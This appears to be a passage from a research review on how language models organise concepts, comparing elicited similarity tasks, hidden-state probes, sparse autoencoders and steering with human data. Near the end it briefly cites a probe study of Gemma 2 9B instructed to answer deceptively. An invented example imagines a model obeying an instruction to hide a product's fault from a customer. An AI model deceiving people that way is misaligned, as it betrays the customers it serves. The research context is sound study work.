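Structural coherence is the degree to which different tasks given to the same respondent yield the same similarity structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared it in people and language models, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The main language model was OpenAI's GPT-3.

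| Task | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing features, then checking every feature against every item | 1,003 participants in a Belgian study of 295 objects, then four raters | Five lists per item, then a yes-or-no question for each combination |
| Anchored triads | 18 American online workers, 200 judgments each | The same triads |
| Rating pairs from 1 to 7 | 10 American online workers, each rating all 435 pairs | All 435 pairs |

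In the feature task, two items are similar if they share many features. Suresh and colleagues turned each task's results into a three-dimensional map and compared the maps by the squared Procrustes correlation, which is 1 minus the share of the squared spread that remains as gaps between the maps after the best fit. The two maps of honesty, fairness, obedience and caution that differed by 8 percent would score 0.92. Two random scatters of 30 points in three dimensions would typically score about 0.07.

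| | People: features | People: triads | People: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: features** | – | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| **People: triads** | 0.96 | – | 0.72 |
| **People: ratings** | 0.84 | 0.72 | – |
| **GPT-3: features** | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| **GPT-3: triads** | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| **GPT-3: ratings** | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The human maps were similar even though the features came from Dutch speakers in the early 2000s and the other answers from English speakers about twenty years later. GPT-3's ratings matched none of the human maps well, and they accounted for less than half the variance in the maps from GPT-3's own features and triads. Suresh and colleagues also gave the triads and ratings to two open models from Google's FLAN family. The ratings from one of them, FLAN-T5 XXL, did not even separate the animals from the tools.

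Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may lack a conceptual "core". Some theories of human memory hold that people draw on the same store of knowledge about crocodiles whether they are naming one, describing one or comparing one with a lizard. A language model, by contrast, computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text, including the instructions, so changing the instructions could change the structure behind its answers. Asking the language models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to the human ones, but it made only some of the models more coherent, and none came near the human level.

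### How much two categories explain

The high scores may be due more to the items than to the respondents. Tools and reptiles are so different that almost any sensible answer separates them, and the distance between the two groups then largely determines the score. If that separation accounts for 90 percent of the squared spread on each of two maps, the maps would score about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 even if their arrangements within each group were unrelated. A share of 85 percent would produce 0.72, the lowest human score, and 98 percent would produce 0.96, the highest.

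The same suspicion applies to the triads. With 15 items of each kind, 52 percent of random anchored triads offer one option from the anchor's own category and one from the other. If respondents always chose the same-category option in these triads and guessed in the rest, a map showing only the two categories would correctly predict all of the first group and half of the second, or 76 percent of their answers. Suresh and colleagues' human map predicted 75 percent of new human choices, and GPT-3's map predicted 78 percent of GPT-3's. The answers may have had finer structure, but people and GPT-3 could have produced these figures without it.

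Some triads give little basis for a finer judgment. In one, the models had to choose whether an anvil was more like a caiman or a tortoise. Three of the four language model versions in the paper's examples picked the caiman and one picked the tortoise, and it's hard to say what either answer shows. But both FLAN models clearly failed on another triad, where they judged a shovel to be more like an alligator than a spanner.

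Boster found that agreement also depends on which birds people classify. American undergraduates with no knowledge of South American birds sorted specimens into a structure resembling those of scientists and two Peruvian peoples, the Aguaruna and Huambisa. Agreement was stronger for birds from well-separated groups, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers, than for songbirds, which are closely related.

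People can agree perfectly for different reasons. In Boster's example, three people all pick the gull as the odd one out from a gull, a jay and a cardinal. One picks it for its webbed feet, another for its long beak, and the third for its uncrested head. These features occur together in nature, so each reason leads to the same choice. To check for this, Boster and D'Andrade took 16 measurements of each bird's size and colour and estimated how much weight each group gave them. They found that the groups relied on largely the same features.

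The natural remedy for Suresh and colleagues' data is to compare the maps again for tools alone and for reptiles alone. All three human scores were significantly better than chance, but shuffling all 30 labels mixes reptiles with tools, so almost any sensible map will score better than the shuffled versions. Shuffling labels only within each category would test whether the tasks agree on anything finer than the difference between tools and reptiles.

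The virtues have no such obvious division, which makes them a harder domain and probably a more informative one. People might also be less coherent about them. A forum post, *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs*, points out that the items were all concrete things and argues that seeing and handling such things gives people a stable core for these concepts, which language models necessarily lack. If that is right, the human scores for hammers and geckos are a poor standard for loyalty and obedience, which people can't see or handle.

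### One poor task or no stable core

Most of the incoherence among GPT-3's three tasks comes from its ratings. Its features and triads shared 72 percent of their variance, as much as people's triads and ratings did. This suggests that GPT-3 has some stable structure, since without one all three tasks should disagree. Its features also matched the human ratings better (0.89) than the human triads did (0.72). Suresh and colleagues write in their conclusion that GPT-3's triads aligned poorly with the human feature lists, but they report a match of 0.82.

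GPT-3 may have been bad at rating. It separated tools from reptiles in both of the other tasks, so it evidently had the information, but its ratings must have reflected that division only weakly, since the scores depend so heavily on it. Unlike the other tasks, rating requires the respondent to convert similarities into numbers and use those numbers consistently 435 times. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane noted that some people struggle with rating scales too, and this isn't taken to mean that those people lack concepts. A year later, in De Deyne's study, GPT-4's ratings of word pairs predicted people's triad choices well. That study used different words, instructions and a different scale, so it isn't a replication, but it shows that a language model's ratings can be informative.

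Random variation in the ratings could also lower the measured agreement in every comparison that includes them. Suppose triads and ratings correlate at 0.50, and two halves of the triad data correlate at 0.90. If two halves of the ratings also correlate at 0.90, correcting for reliability raises the correlation between tasks only to 0.56, so the tasks do recover different structures. If the halves of the ratings correlate at only 0.35, the corrected figure is 0.89, so the structures are nearly the same and noise in the ratings explains most of the apparent disagreement. Suresh and colleagues report high agreement among the people who rated the pairs (0.98), but no equivalent figure for GPT-3.

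GPT-3's score for features also depends on a checking step. Its lists linked items to features 786 times, and some of the links were odd, such as wings for an anvil. Suresh and colleagues then asked GPT-3 about all 17,400 combinations of item and feature, and it answered yes to 7,845 (45 percent). Maps built from these answers matched the human maps better than maps built from the raw lists did. The comparison is fair because the human data also went through a checking stage. But GPT-3's most human-like result came mainly from a long series of yes-or-no questions, and a study that stopped after the listing would have reported lower scores.

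No one took part in more than one of the human tasks. The human scores therefore measure agreement between the averages of three different groups, while GPT-3's scores measure agreement within one system. The differences in language and population make the human result more impressive, but averaging also removes individual quirks that might have lowered the scores. To find out whether a person is more coherent than a language model, a researcher would need to have the same people do all three tasks and calculate a score for each person.

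GPT-3 also received only one prompt per task, so a difference between tasks could equally come from the wording of the prompts. Adding "my" to three kin terms changed which one most American English speakers picked as the odd one out, and rewording the rating prompt might have changed GPT-3's map just as much.

The argument from context also has a gap. A word's representation can vary with the text around it while the relations between words stay much the same, just as a map can move or turn without changing any distance on it. People's similarity judgments also depend on context, as Tversky showed with countries. Whether a language model's relations hold across tasks is an empirical question, and GPT-3's results on the feature and triad tasks are some evidence that many of them do.

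The three tasks gave less consistent maps for GPT-3 than for humans. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this result is weak evidence about current language models. Studdiford and colleagues tested far newer systems, but they used only triads, and one task can't show whether different tasks agree.

### Consistent answers that miss the point

Suppose a language model grouped virtues by how the words end, regardless of what they mean. It would put fairness with kindness and honesty with loyalty in every sort, triad and rating task. The resulting map would have perfect structural coherence but would not show how the model organizes virtues as concepts.

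Huynh (2026) found something like this in *Consistency Without Alignment*, using a task adapted from a board game. The respondent sees two lists of ten objects and learns which pair, such as grapefruit and faucet, is the target. It has to help another player find that pair among the 100 possible ones by sending one description from a fixed list. The size questions have six descriptions, ranging from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier.

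A player could sensibly send either the description that fits best or the one that best narrows down the possibilities. Here the best fit is "about the size of a football", but 468 of the study's 1,118 objects fall in that size range, so it rules out rather little. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but covers only 231 objects, so the other player has a better chance of guessing the pair. Huynh could calculate exactly which description a player would send under each strategy and how a player choosing at random would score.

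Huynh tested seven small language models, six from the Qwen3 family and one OLMo-2 model. Huynh compared the probabilities the models gave to the descriptions instead of having them write an answer. Long descriptions tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, and different scoring rules correct for this in different ways, so Huynh used three, making 21 combinations of model and rule.

Huynh first measured whether the choices depended on the objects. Each item appeared with its descriptions in two orders. Huynh counted how often the choice stayed the same and subtracted the agreement that a general preference for certain descriptions would produce. On 125 size items for which the two strategies disagreed, all 21 combinations showed some dependence on the objects.

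The second measurement was how much the chosen description helped, from 0 for an item's least informative option to 1 for its most informative. Random choice averages 0.46 and the best-fitting description averages 0.69. The 21 combinations scored between 0.46 and 0.67. Eight were statistically indistinguishable from random choice, or 11 after correction for multiple comparisons. In five combinations, the chosen descriptions fitted the target worse than random ones would. Responsiveness to the objects predicted performance poorly, with a correlation of only 0.30 with distance from the random score.

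The language models were responding to something about the objects, but Huynh leaves open what. They may have considered only one of the two objects, for example, which would make the choices depend on the item without helping the other player much. So a score near random on this scale doesn't mean the choices themselves were random. With 125 items, each score has a margin of error of about 0.06, so some of the eight may have been slightly better than chance.

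The scoring rule mattered a good deal, since the two alternative rules selected the same description as the main one only 58 and 63 percent of the time. The answer format mattered even more. When the descriptions were labelled with letters and the language model had to answer with one, its answers in this experiment reflected a preference for particular letters and nothing about the objects. Its choices were no more consistent than chance in any of 32 tests, which covered all four kinds of question in the study, and in 11 of those tests it gave the same letter every time.

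These results provide little evidence about the abilities of current systems. The largest language model tested had 8 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version came close to the best-fit score under the main scoring rule. Only the size questions produced reliable responses to the items, and Huynh has not yet collected human answers. The warning about method still applies, because a language model can react reliably to its input without reacting to the feature the researcher has in mind. Consistency scores, including structural coherence, can't detect the difference.

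### Checks for a study of elicited structure

A study that claims to describe how a language model organizes a domain needs checks for several different mistakes.

| Check | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Several tasks with the same items | Treating the product of one task as a general structure |
| Several wordings of each prompt | Blaming the task for an effect of the wording |
| Two batches of answers to each wording | Taking noise for a different structure |
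| Simulated respondents that answer at random or by a trivial rule | Reading meaning into results that need none |
| A reference chosen before the data come in | Accepting stable answers to the wrong question |

The comparisons between batches, wordings and tasks only make sense together. Suppose two batches of triads from one prompt correlate at 0.95, two wordings of the triad prompt at 0.90, and triads and ratings at 0.60. If two wordings of the rating prompt also correlate at 0.90, the gap between triads and ratings is probably an effect of the task. If they correlate at only 0.60, changing the wording of the rating prompt alters the results as much as switching from ratings to triads, and the researcher has no grounds for attributing the gap to the task.

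The tasks should also differ in what they require the model to do. Odd-one-out and anchored triads are so similar that a habit such as choosing the last option could affect both. A pile sort, a triad test and a set of yes-or-no questions about features have less in common, so agreement among them is stronger evidence. Where possible, the model should answer with the item's name. If a study needs letter labels, the researcher should reassign them at random and check that the model's choice follows the item rather than the letter.

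Researchers can simulate respondents with little effort by writing a short program that answers every question at random. They then scale, cluster and compare its answers in the same way as the real ones. Other programs can follow a trivial rule, such as grouping virtues by word ending or word frequency. For Suresh and colleagues' items, the rule would be to separate animals from tools. A language model's map is worth interpreting only if it agrees with the other tasks, or with people, better than these programs do.

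An independent reference is the hardest check to supply, because there is no official answer to how similar two virtues are. One option is to follow Romney and D'Andrade and write down two rival analyses that predict different choices. For example, a language model should group obedience with loyalty if it sorts virtues by whom they serve, but with caution if it sorts them by how much risk they involve. Another option is to predict the model's behaviour on a task that doesn't mention similarity. The model could read that a person is obedient, then estimate how likely that person is to be loyal, cautious or curious. If the map is accurate, virtues close to obedience should get higher estimates than distant ones.

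The researcher can also test the tasks on a known structure. The prompt could describe eight invented customs whose features divide them into clear groups, and the language model would then sort them, compare them in triads and rate them. If its sorts and triads recovered the groups but its ratings didn't, the researcher would have good reason to distrust its ratings of virtues too. The test wouldn't show how the model organizes virtues, since the structure comes from the prompt.

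## Elicited structure compared with embeddings, probes and hidden states

Romney and D'Andrade could test their account of kin terms only by collecting more answers from students. With a language model whose weights are public, a researcher can also compare an elicited map with the numbers that the model computes while processing the same words. Researchers can make this comparison in several ways, which are suited to different questions.

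### How the alternatives work

Static word embeddings such as FastText give each word one fixed position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual measure of how alike two positions $a$ and $b$ are is cosine similarity, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

If honesty were at (3, 1), fairness at (2, 2) and obedience at (0, 2), the similarity would be 0.89 for honesty and fairness and 0.32 for honesty and obedience. These figures form a similarity matrix like any other, but they describe how people use the words rather than anything specific to the language model under study. Static embeddings are therefore most useful as a baseline. If FastText predicts a model's triad choices as well as the model's own hidden states do, patterns of word use may be enough to explain the choices.

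A word's hidden state depends on the surrounding text and the layer, so the researcher has to choose both. Hidden-state vectors also tend to share a large common component, which makes every pair look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average leaves them pointing in opposite directions. Researchers often subtract the average over all words before comparing the vectors.

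A probe tests hidden states for a property that the researcher names in advance. To look for a distinction between virtues that concern other people and virtues that don't, the researcher labels many words, trains a linear classifier on their hidden states, and tests it on new words. The eight virtues alone would be far too few, because each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier can almost always split eight words into two groups in any of the 256 possible ways, including meaningless ones.

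*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that even with plenty of data, a probe can score well by memorizing which words carry which label. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 92 percent on real labels and 88 percent on random ones is weak evidence that the hidden states encode the distinction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend simple probes because a complex probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the hidden states.

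A sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state $h$ from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary of directions $D$. If $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, training minimizes

$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalizes heavy use of features, much as SPoSE's penalty pushes most of an item's weights to zero. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the features almost never activate. They also report that several features may encode one concept, and that a specific feature can absorb a general one. For example, a "virtue" feature might stay inactive for honesty because a separate honesty feature already covers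 it.

Interventions change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output. Amnesic probing removes whatever a probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the altered state is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves (0, 4). If the model then does worse on a task, the removed information probably mattered for that task. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the information, because other parts of the network can hold a copy. Activation patching copies part of a hidden state from one prompt into another. Steering pushes the hidden state in a chosen direction. Leckie and colleagues used it to make models switch between kinds of animal.

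| Method | Access needed | What the researcher imposes | Evidence that the language model uses the information | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile sorts and triads | Answers only | The items and the question | Good for the task itself, none for other tasks | Effects of wording, item order and answer format |
| Static word embeddings | None | The items | None | Several senses of a word share one position |
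| Hidden-state similarity | Hidden states | The items, context and layer | None | A common component, or an unsuitable layer or context |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | The property and its labels | None | Memorized words and correlated properties |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states and a trained autoencoder | The names of the features | None | Inactive, duplicate and absorbed features |
| Intervention | Ability to change hidden states | The change and the behaviour to measure | Direct, for the behaviour measured | Damage to other information, or copies that hide an effect |

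### Information that a language model holds without using

Several recent experiments have found information in hidden states that had little to do with the output. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74 percent of the trials that a language model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2 percent by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the study of taxonomies. Its method could often recover an item's parent category from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B, but changing the directions it had identified did little to control which words the model predicted.

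In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true, using Gemma 2 9B instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for 16 random ones. The probe's direction therefore gave some information about which features influenced the answers, but was a poor guide on its own.

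A model can also use information that probes can barely read, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks a distinction. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the middle-layer states of image patches showing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those patches' states, but changing the states had no effect on the answer.

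### Seventeen million trials with 5,000 nouns

In *From Associations to Activations*, presented at ICML, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a language model's answers reveal its hidden states. They ran two tasks on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. The tasks used 5,000 common English nouns and took more than 17.5 million trials.

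In the forced-choice task, the model was given a cue noun and a list of 16 others, and picked the two most similar or closely related to the cue. The 313 lists for each cue together included every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model gave five words that came to mind for the cue, and did this 126 times for each cue. Each task therefore produced a little over 600 answers per cue.

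The researchers then compared cues by the answers models gave. If a model picks "trust" and "justice" for both honesty and fairness, those two cues count as more similar. The researchers gave less weight to words that came up for nearly every cue, and measured similarity as the cosine between two cues' rows of answers.

They took each noun's hidden states from every layer except the initial embeddings, in four contexts: an average over 50 ordinary sentences, the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They correlated the similarities from hidden states with those from answers across 500,000 pairs of nouns. They used FastText, BERT (an older language model), and the average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models as references.

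| Compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation | Shared among the five nearest nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 | 51% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% |

Schiekiera and colleagues describe forced choice as recovering about 58 percent of the alignment that the other models achieve (0.43 / 0.74). Squaring the correlations widens the gap. Forced choice shares 18 percent of its variance with the hidden states, while the other models share 55 percent.

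The hidden states also did not share a single structure across contexts and layers. Forced choice correlated with them at 0.35 when the nouns appeared in ordinary sentences and at 0.46 when they appeared in either task's instructions. The best-matching layer was about 30 percent of the way through the model for the meaning question and the task instructions, but about 72 percent of the way through for ordinary sentences. The average correlation for a single model and context ranged from 0.08 (Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary sentences) to 0.55 (Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions).

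A model's answers might match its hidden states only because both resemble those of every other language model. To check, the researchers set aside a fifth of the nouns and predicted the hidden-state similarities among them with a regression fitted to the rest. FastText, BERT and the other seven models together explained 56.9 percent of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. Forced choice therefore carried a little information specific to the model. The gain from forced choice reached 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B with ordinary sentences, but the average gain fell to 0.4 points when the researchers didn't subtract the average hidden state first.

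In a separate test, a classifier identified which of the eight models had produced a cue's similarity profile 99.96 percent of the time from forced choice and 58.7 percent from free association, where chance was 12.5 percent. These results suggest larger differences between models, but they don't show that the models organize the nouns very differently, because a classifier can rely on any consistent tendency, such as a general preference for certain words.

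### Why forced choice did better

The tasks produced about the same number of answers, but the free-association answers were more repetitive. On average, a model gave only 22 different words per cue, out of more than 18,000 that it used across all the cues. Two unrelated cues usually have no answers in common, so most pairs have a similarity of zero, and their scores don't separate fairly different nouns from utterly different ones. In the forced-choice task, a model picked about 600 different words per cue from a fixed set of 5,000. Two unrelated cues would share about 75 of them by chance, and related cues would share more, so the resulting table is dense, with a graded value for nearly every pair.

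The nearest-neighbour results fit this explanation. Free association found a noun's five closest neighbours almost as well as forced choice did, since close neighbours do share associations, but it fell behind when the comparison covered all pairs. Compressing the free-association table into fewer dimensions also improved its match with the hidden states, which is expected if empty cells were the problem.

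Density may not be the whole explanation, because the instructions also differed. The forced-choice instructions were to pick similar or related words, while the free-association instructions were to give whatever words came to mind. Randomly deleting forced choices until both tables were equally sparse would help separate the two effects.

Schiekiera and colleagues didn't test triads but suggest them for future work. The same reasoning favours triads over free lists for finding how items are related. A balanced set of triads gives every pair a score, while a free list gives no information about an item such as caution unless the respondent names it. The choice of task may matter more for virtues than for animals. Forced choice beat free association by about 0.3 for nouns about thought, attributes and feelings, but only by 0.10 for food and 0.15 for animals and plants.

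### Triads answered by hidden states

Researchers can get a model's answer to a triad from its hidden states instead of its written response. To test whether honesty is more like fairness or obedience, they can take the hidden states of all three words and check which option has the higher cosine similarity with honesty. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) did this for 32 open models on 2,539 anchored triads, each judged by at least 17 people. It also prompted the instruction-tuned models with the triads in words. The study measured how often the models' choices matched the human majority, which individual people matched 82 percent of the time.

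| Instruction-tuned model | Choice from hidden states | Choice from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

The smallest models had hidden states about as human-like as those of the largest models, but their answers were no better than guesses. Someone who saw only Llama 3.2 1B's answers might conclude that it had no useful concept of similarity. This supports the worry that some maps from weak models are mostly noise. That worry matters less for current frontier systems, which follow instructions far better than a 1-billion-parameter model.

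The hidden-state scores are slightly inflated because Linhardt and colleagues reported the layer that best matched the human choices for each model. Equal scores also don't mean that a model's answers and its hidden states give the same choices. Two sets of choices that each match people on 80 percent of the triads could match each other on anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. The results for the larger models are therefore compatible with answers that follow the hidden states closely or often depart from them.

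The paper's title comes from a triad that asked whether "cat" is closer to "rat" or "meow". Most people chose "meow", but the hidden states of every model without instruction tuning favoured "rat". Similarly, in card sorting, people often grouped items by theme, while language models grouped them by kind.

The study also offers evidence on why instruction tuning made triad maps more human-like among the 77 open models in the earlier comparison. Instruction tuning seems to change the representations themselves in some model families and hardly at all in others, so better answering may not explain the whole effect. Hidden states don't depend on the ability to answer, and instruction tuning raised their score from 66 to 79 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 81 to 82 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

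### Concepts drawn out by definitions

Single words are awkward items because many have several meanings. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used descriptions of concepts in the THINGS database. They showed the base Llama 3 70B model some descriptions, each followed by the matching word, then a new description such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". They took the hidden state from which the model predicts "moon" as its representation of the concept.

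The model named the right word 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24. The similarities among the concepts correlated at 0.80 with those from a 120-example prompt when the model saw one example, and at 0.97 when it saw 24. Most of the structure was present even with one example, but a researcher who used only one would have recorded a noticeably different structure from one who used 120.

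These representations matched human judgments better than static embeddings. On a standard set of similarity ratings for word pairs, their correlation with human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText. On odd-one-out choices among the THINGS objects, they predicted 52 percent of people's choices, and FastText predicted 43 percent. The best possible score is about 68 percent because people differ in their choices. Wrong predictions were most common where people had relied on colour or texture, the same properties that GPT-3.5 and Gemini neglected in their triad answers.

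Xu and colleagues caution that the model doesn't necessarily draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text. Mapping virtues this way also requires someone to write their definitions, and the wording may affect the map. If the definitions of courage and caution both mention danger, the two virtues may be close together for that reason, which would be prompt echo in the hidden states instead of in the answers. Using several independently written definitions of each virtue would show how far the map depends on the wording.

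### Steering similarity judgments

If a direction in the hidden states encodes the size of objects, pushing the states along it should make a model judge similarity by size. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested this with 46 round objects, 25 artifacts and 21 fruits or vegetables. Size varied about equally in both groups. People had judged anchored triads of these objects by size or by kind, and the researchers built one map from the size judgments and another from the kind judgments.

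The researchers gave 2,500 triads to two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B. Some prompts named size or kind as the basis for similarity, and others asked only which item was most similar. In other conditions, they kept the prompt neutral and altered the hidden states. They inserted a state taken from worked examples, added the average difference in hidden states between two sets of examples, or (in one Gemma model) changed features from a sparse autoencoder.

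With a neutral prompt and no intervention, the models' maps correlated more strongly with the human map for kind (0.71 to 0.79) than with the human map for size (0.50 to 0.57). A triad test that asks only about "similarity" therefore favours one way of comparing things, even though nobody chose it. The models may also have a default way of comparing the eight virtues.

Naming the property in the prompt gave more correct answers than any intervention. It also gave more human-like maps for kind, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.26 to 0.66 for the interventions. For size, the maps from prompting were not clearly more human-like, and telling Qwen to judge by size lowered its correlation with the human size map from 0.57 to 0.34. This may be because people let kind influence their judgments of size a little, so a model that followed the instruction strictly would match them less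 well.

Studdiford and colleagues suggest that methods which give little control may have found parts of the model that don't drive its behaviour. But an intervention may also fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or at the wrong strength, or because the model has the same information elsewhere. For now, rewording the prompt changes a similarity structure more reliably than editing the hidden states does, but it can't show which internal information produced the change.

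### Elicited answers in a shared vector space

Embeddings can also be used to measure elicited answers. In an October 2026 proposal, *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz starts with short answers about a concept, such as three free associations. A template turns them into a sentence of the form "Honesty is associated with trust, truth and friends", and a sentence encoder maps the whole sentence to a single point. Each point represents one respondent's answer about one concept, so the distance between two respondents' points for the same concept measures how differently they understand it. A triad map instead shows how concepts relate to each other.

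As a demonstration, Durstewitz compared 20 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash with human associations for 25 sensitive concepts, such as violence and discrimination. For 22 of them, Gemini's answers were closer on average to people's answers than people's answers were to each other. Suicide was the only concept for which Gemini's answers were significantly further away. The distances between people varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between Gemini's runs.

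Simple geometry can explain why Gemini was closer. If people's answers scatter evenly around a centre, the average squared distance between two people is twice the average squared distance from a person to the centre. A respondent who always gives the most typical answers will therefore be closer to people than they are to each other. Durstewitz also interprets Gemini's associations as typical, and the result is evidence for that, not for Gemini understanding the concepts better than people do.

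The method works on closed models because it needs only their answers. But a separate encoder produces the distances, so they don't describe Gemini's hidden states or any person's mind. Encoders learn mostly from English text and may separate meanings more finely in some subjects than in others. Durstewitz acknowledges both limits. The open format also avoids imposing categories on the answers, but the encoder's training determines which differences between them affect the distances.

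### What agreement would establish

An answer depends on the question, the format and the model's habits of reply, which is a reason to trust hidden states over answers. The gap of 32 points for Llama 3.2 1B shows how much information can be lost this way. But hidden states also depend on a prompt, and both Schiekiera and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that changing it altered the similarities. The experiments with probes also show that a model doesn't always use what a researcher can read from its hidden states, so a map drawn from them may describe relations that never affect what the model does.

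Elicitation is better evidence of what the model uses, at least for the task at hand, because something in the model had to produce the answers. But the same information may not guide other tasks. GPT-4, for example, linked the name Ben with management but then declined to say that women are poor at it. The question may also lead the model to work out relations it would otherwise never compute, so the structure may not have existed before the researcher asked. A model told to choose will say whether an anvil is more like a caiman or a tortoise, and a model told to sort cards will put any deck into piles.

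Ku and colleagues treat the two kinds of evidence as complementary. Drawing on a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, they argue that similarity judgments help reveal a system's representations and procedures, while hidden states show how the network physically carries them out.

If a triad map of 200 words for virtues and vices correlated at 0.6 with hidden states taken from ordinary sentences, the triad format would be unlikely to explain the whole structure, because those sentences contained no triads. Agreement with hidden states taken from the triad prompt would be weaker evidence, since the prompt's wording could have shaped both.

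Even the stronger result wouldn't show that the structure is specific to this model. FastText and other language models might have it too, so the researcher should check how much agreement remains after controlling for them. The result also wouldn't show that the model's answers depended on that layer, or that the structure would affect its decisions. If the two maps differed, the triad answers might be noisy, the researcher might have picked an unsuitable layer or context, or the model might compare virtues by a property that has little influence on the cosine.

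An intervention can test the link directly. If the triad map seems to separate virtues by risk, the researcher can use words other than virtue terms to look for a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes risky conduct from safe conduct. Removing that direction while the model answers the triads should make courage and caution harder to tell apart but leave honesty and fairness where they were. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much the answers change when the hidden states are damaged in any way. If only removing the risk direction has the predicted effect, that is good evidence that the model uses information about risk when it compares virtues.

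## Values: what a language model lists, sorts and acts on

How a language model relates value words may not show how much weight it gives a value in a decision. For example, it could use information about risk every time it compares courage with caution and still recommend a reckless investment. Claims about a model's "values" can refer to at least four things, which require different tasks to study. The results in this table are invented.

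| What the structure describes | Task | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| What the model says people value | List the virtues most people admire | Honesty, kindness and loyalty come first |
| What the model says it values | List the virtues that matter to you | Honesty, fairness and curiosity come first |
| How the model relates value words | Pile sort or triads | Obedience goes with loyalty and caution |
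| What guides the model's choices | Decisions in which virtues conflict | The model obeys an instruction to hide a product's fault from a customer |

All four results could be accurate for the same model. A historian can describe the honour code of duelling aristocrats without sharing it, and a model can predict what people admire or sort obedience with loyalty without giving weight to those values. The second and fourth results are harder to reconcile, because the model lists honesty first and then helps to deceive a customer. They could still both be accurate if honesty outweighs most things in the model's decisions but not a direct instruction.

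Researchers can easily ask about one of these and draw conclusions about another. Pothugunta and Lalor's survey prompts mostly measured what models say people value, while CHOIR's prompts about inner workings called for self-descriptions from the models.

### Schwartz's circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values in a circle. The short definitions here follow Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*

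| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint under social norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to one), universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) |

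The groups are arranged around the circle in this order, so openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, while opposite values have conflicting ones.

Two values are close on this circle if people who give one a high priority tend to do the same for the other. A pile sort measures a different kind of closeness. Someone sorting words might put power with benevolence because both concern dealings with other people, but the theory places them far apart because people who prize one seldom prize the other.

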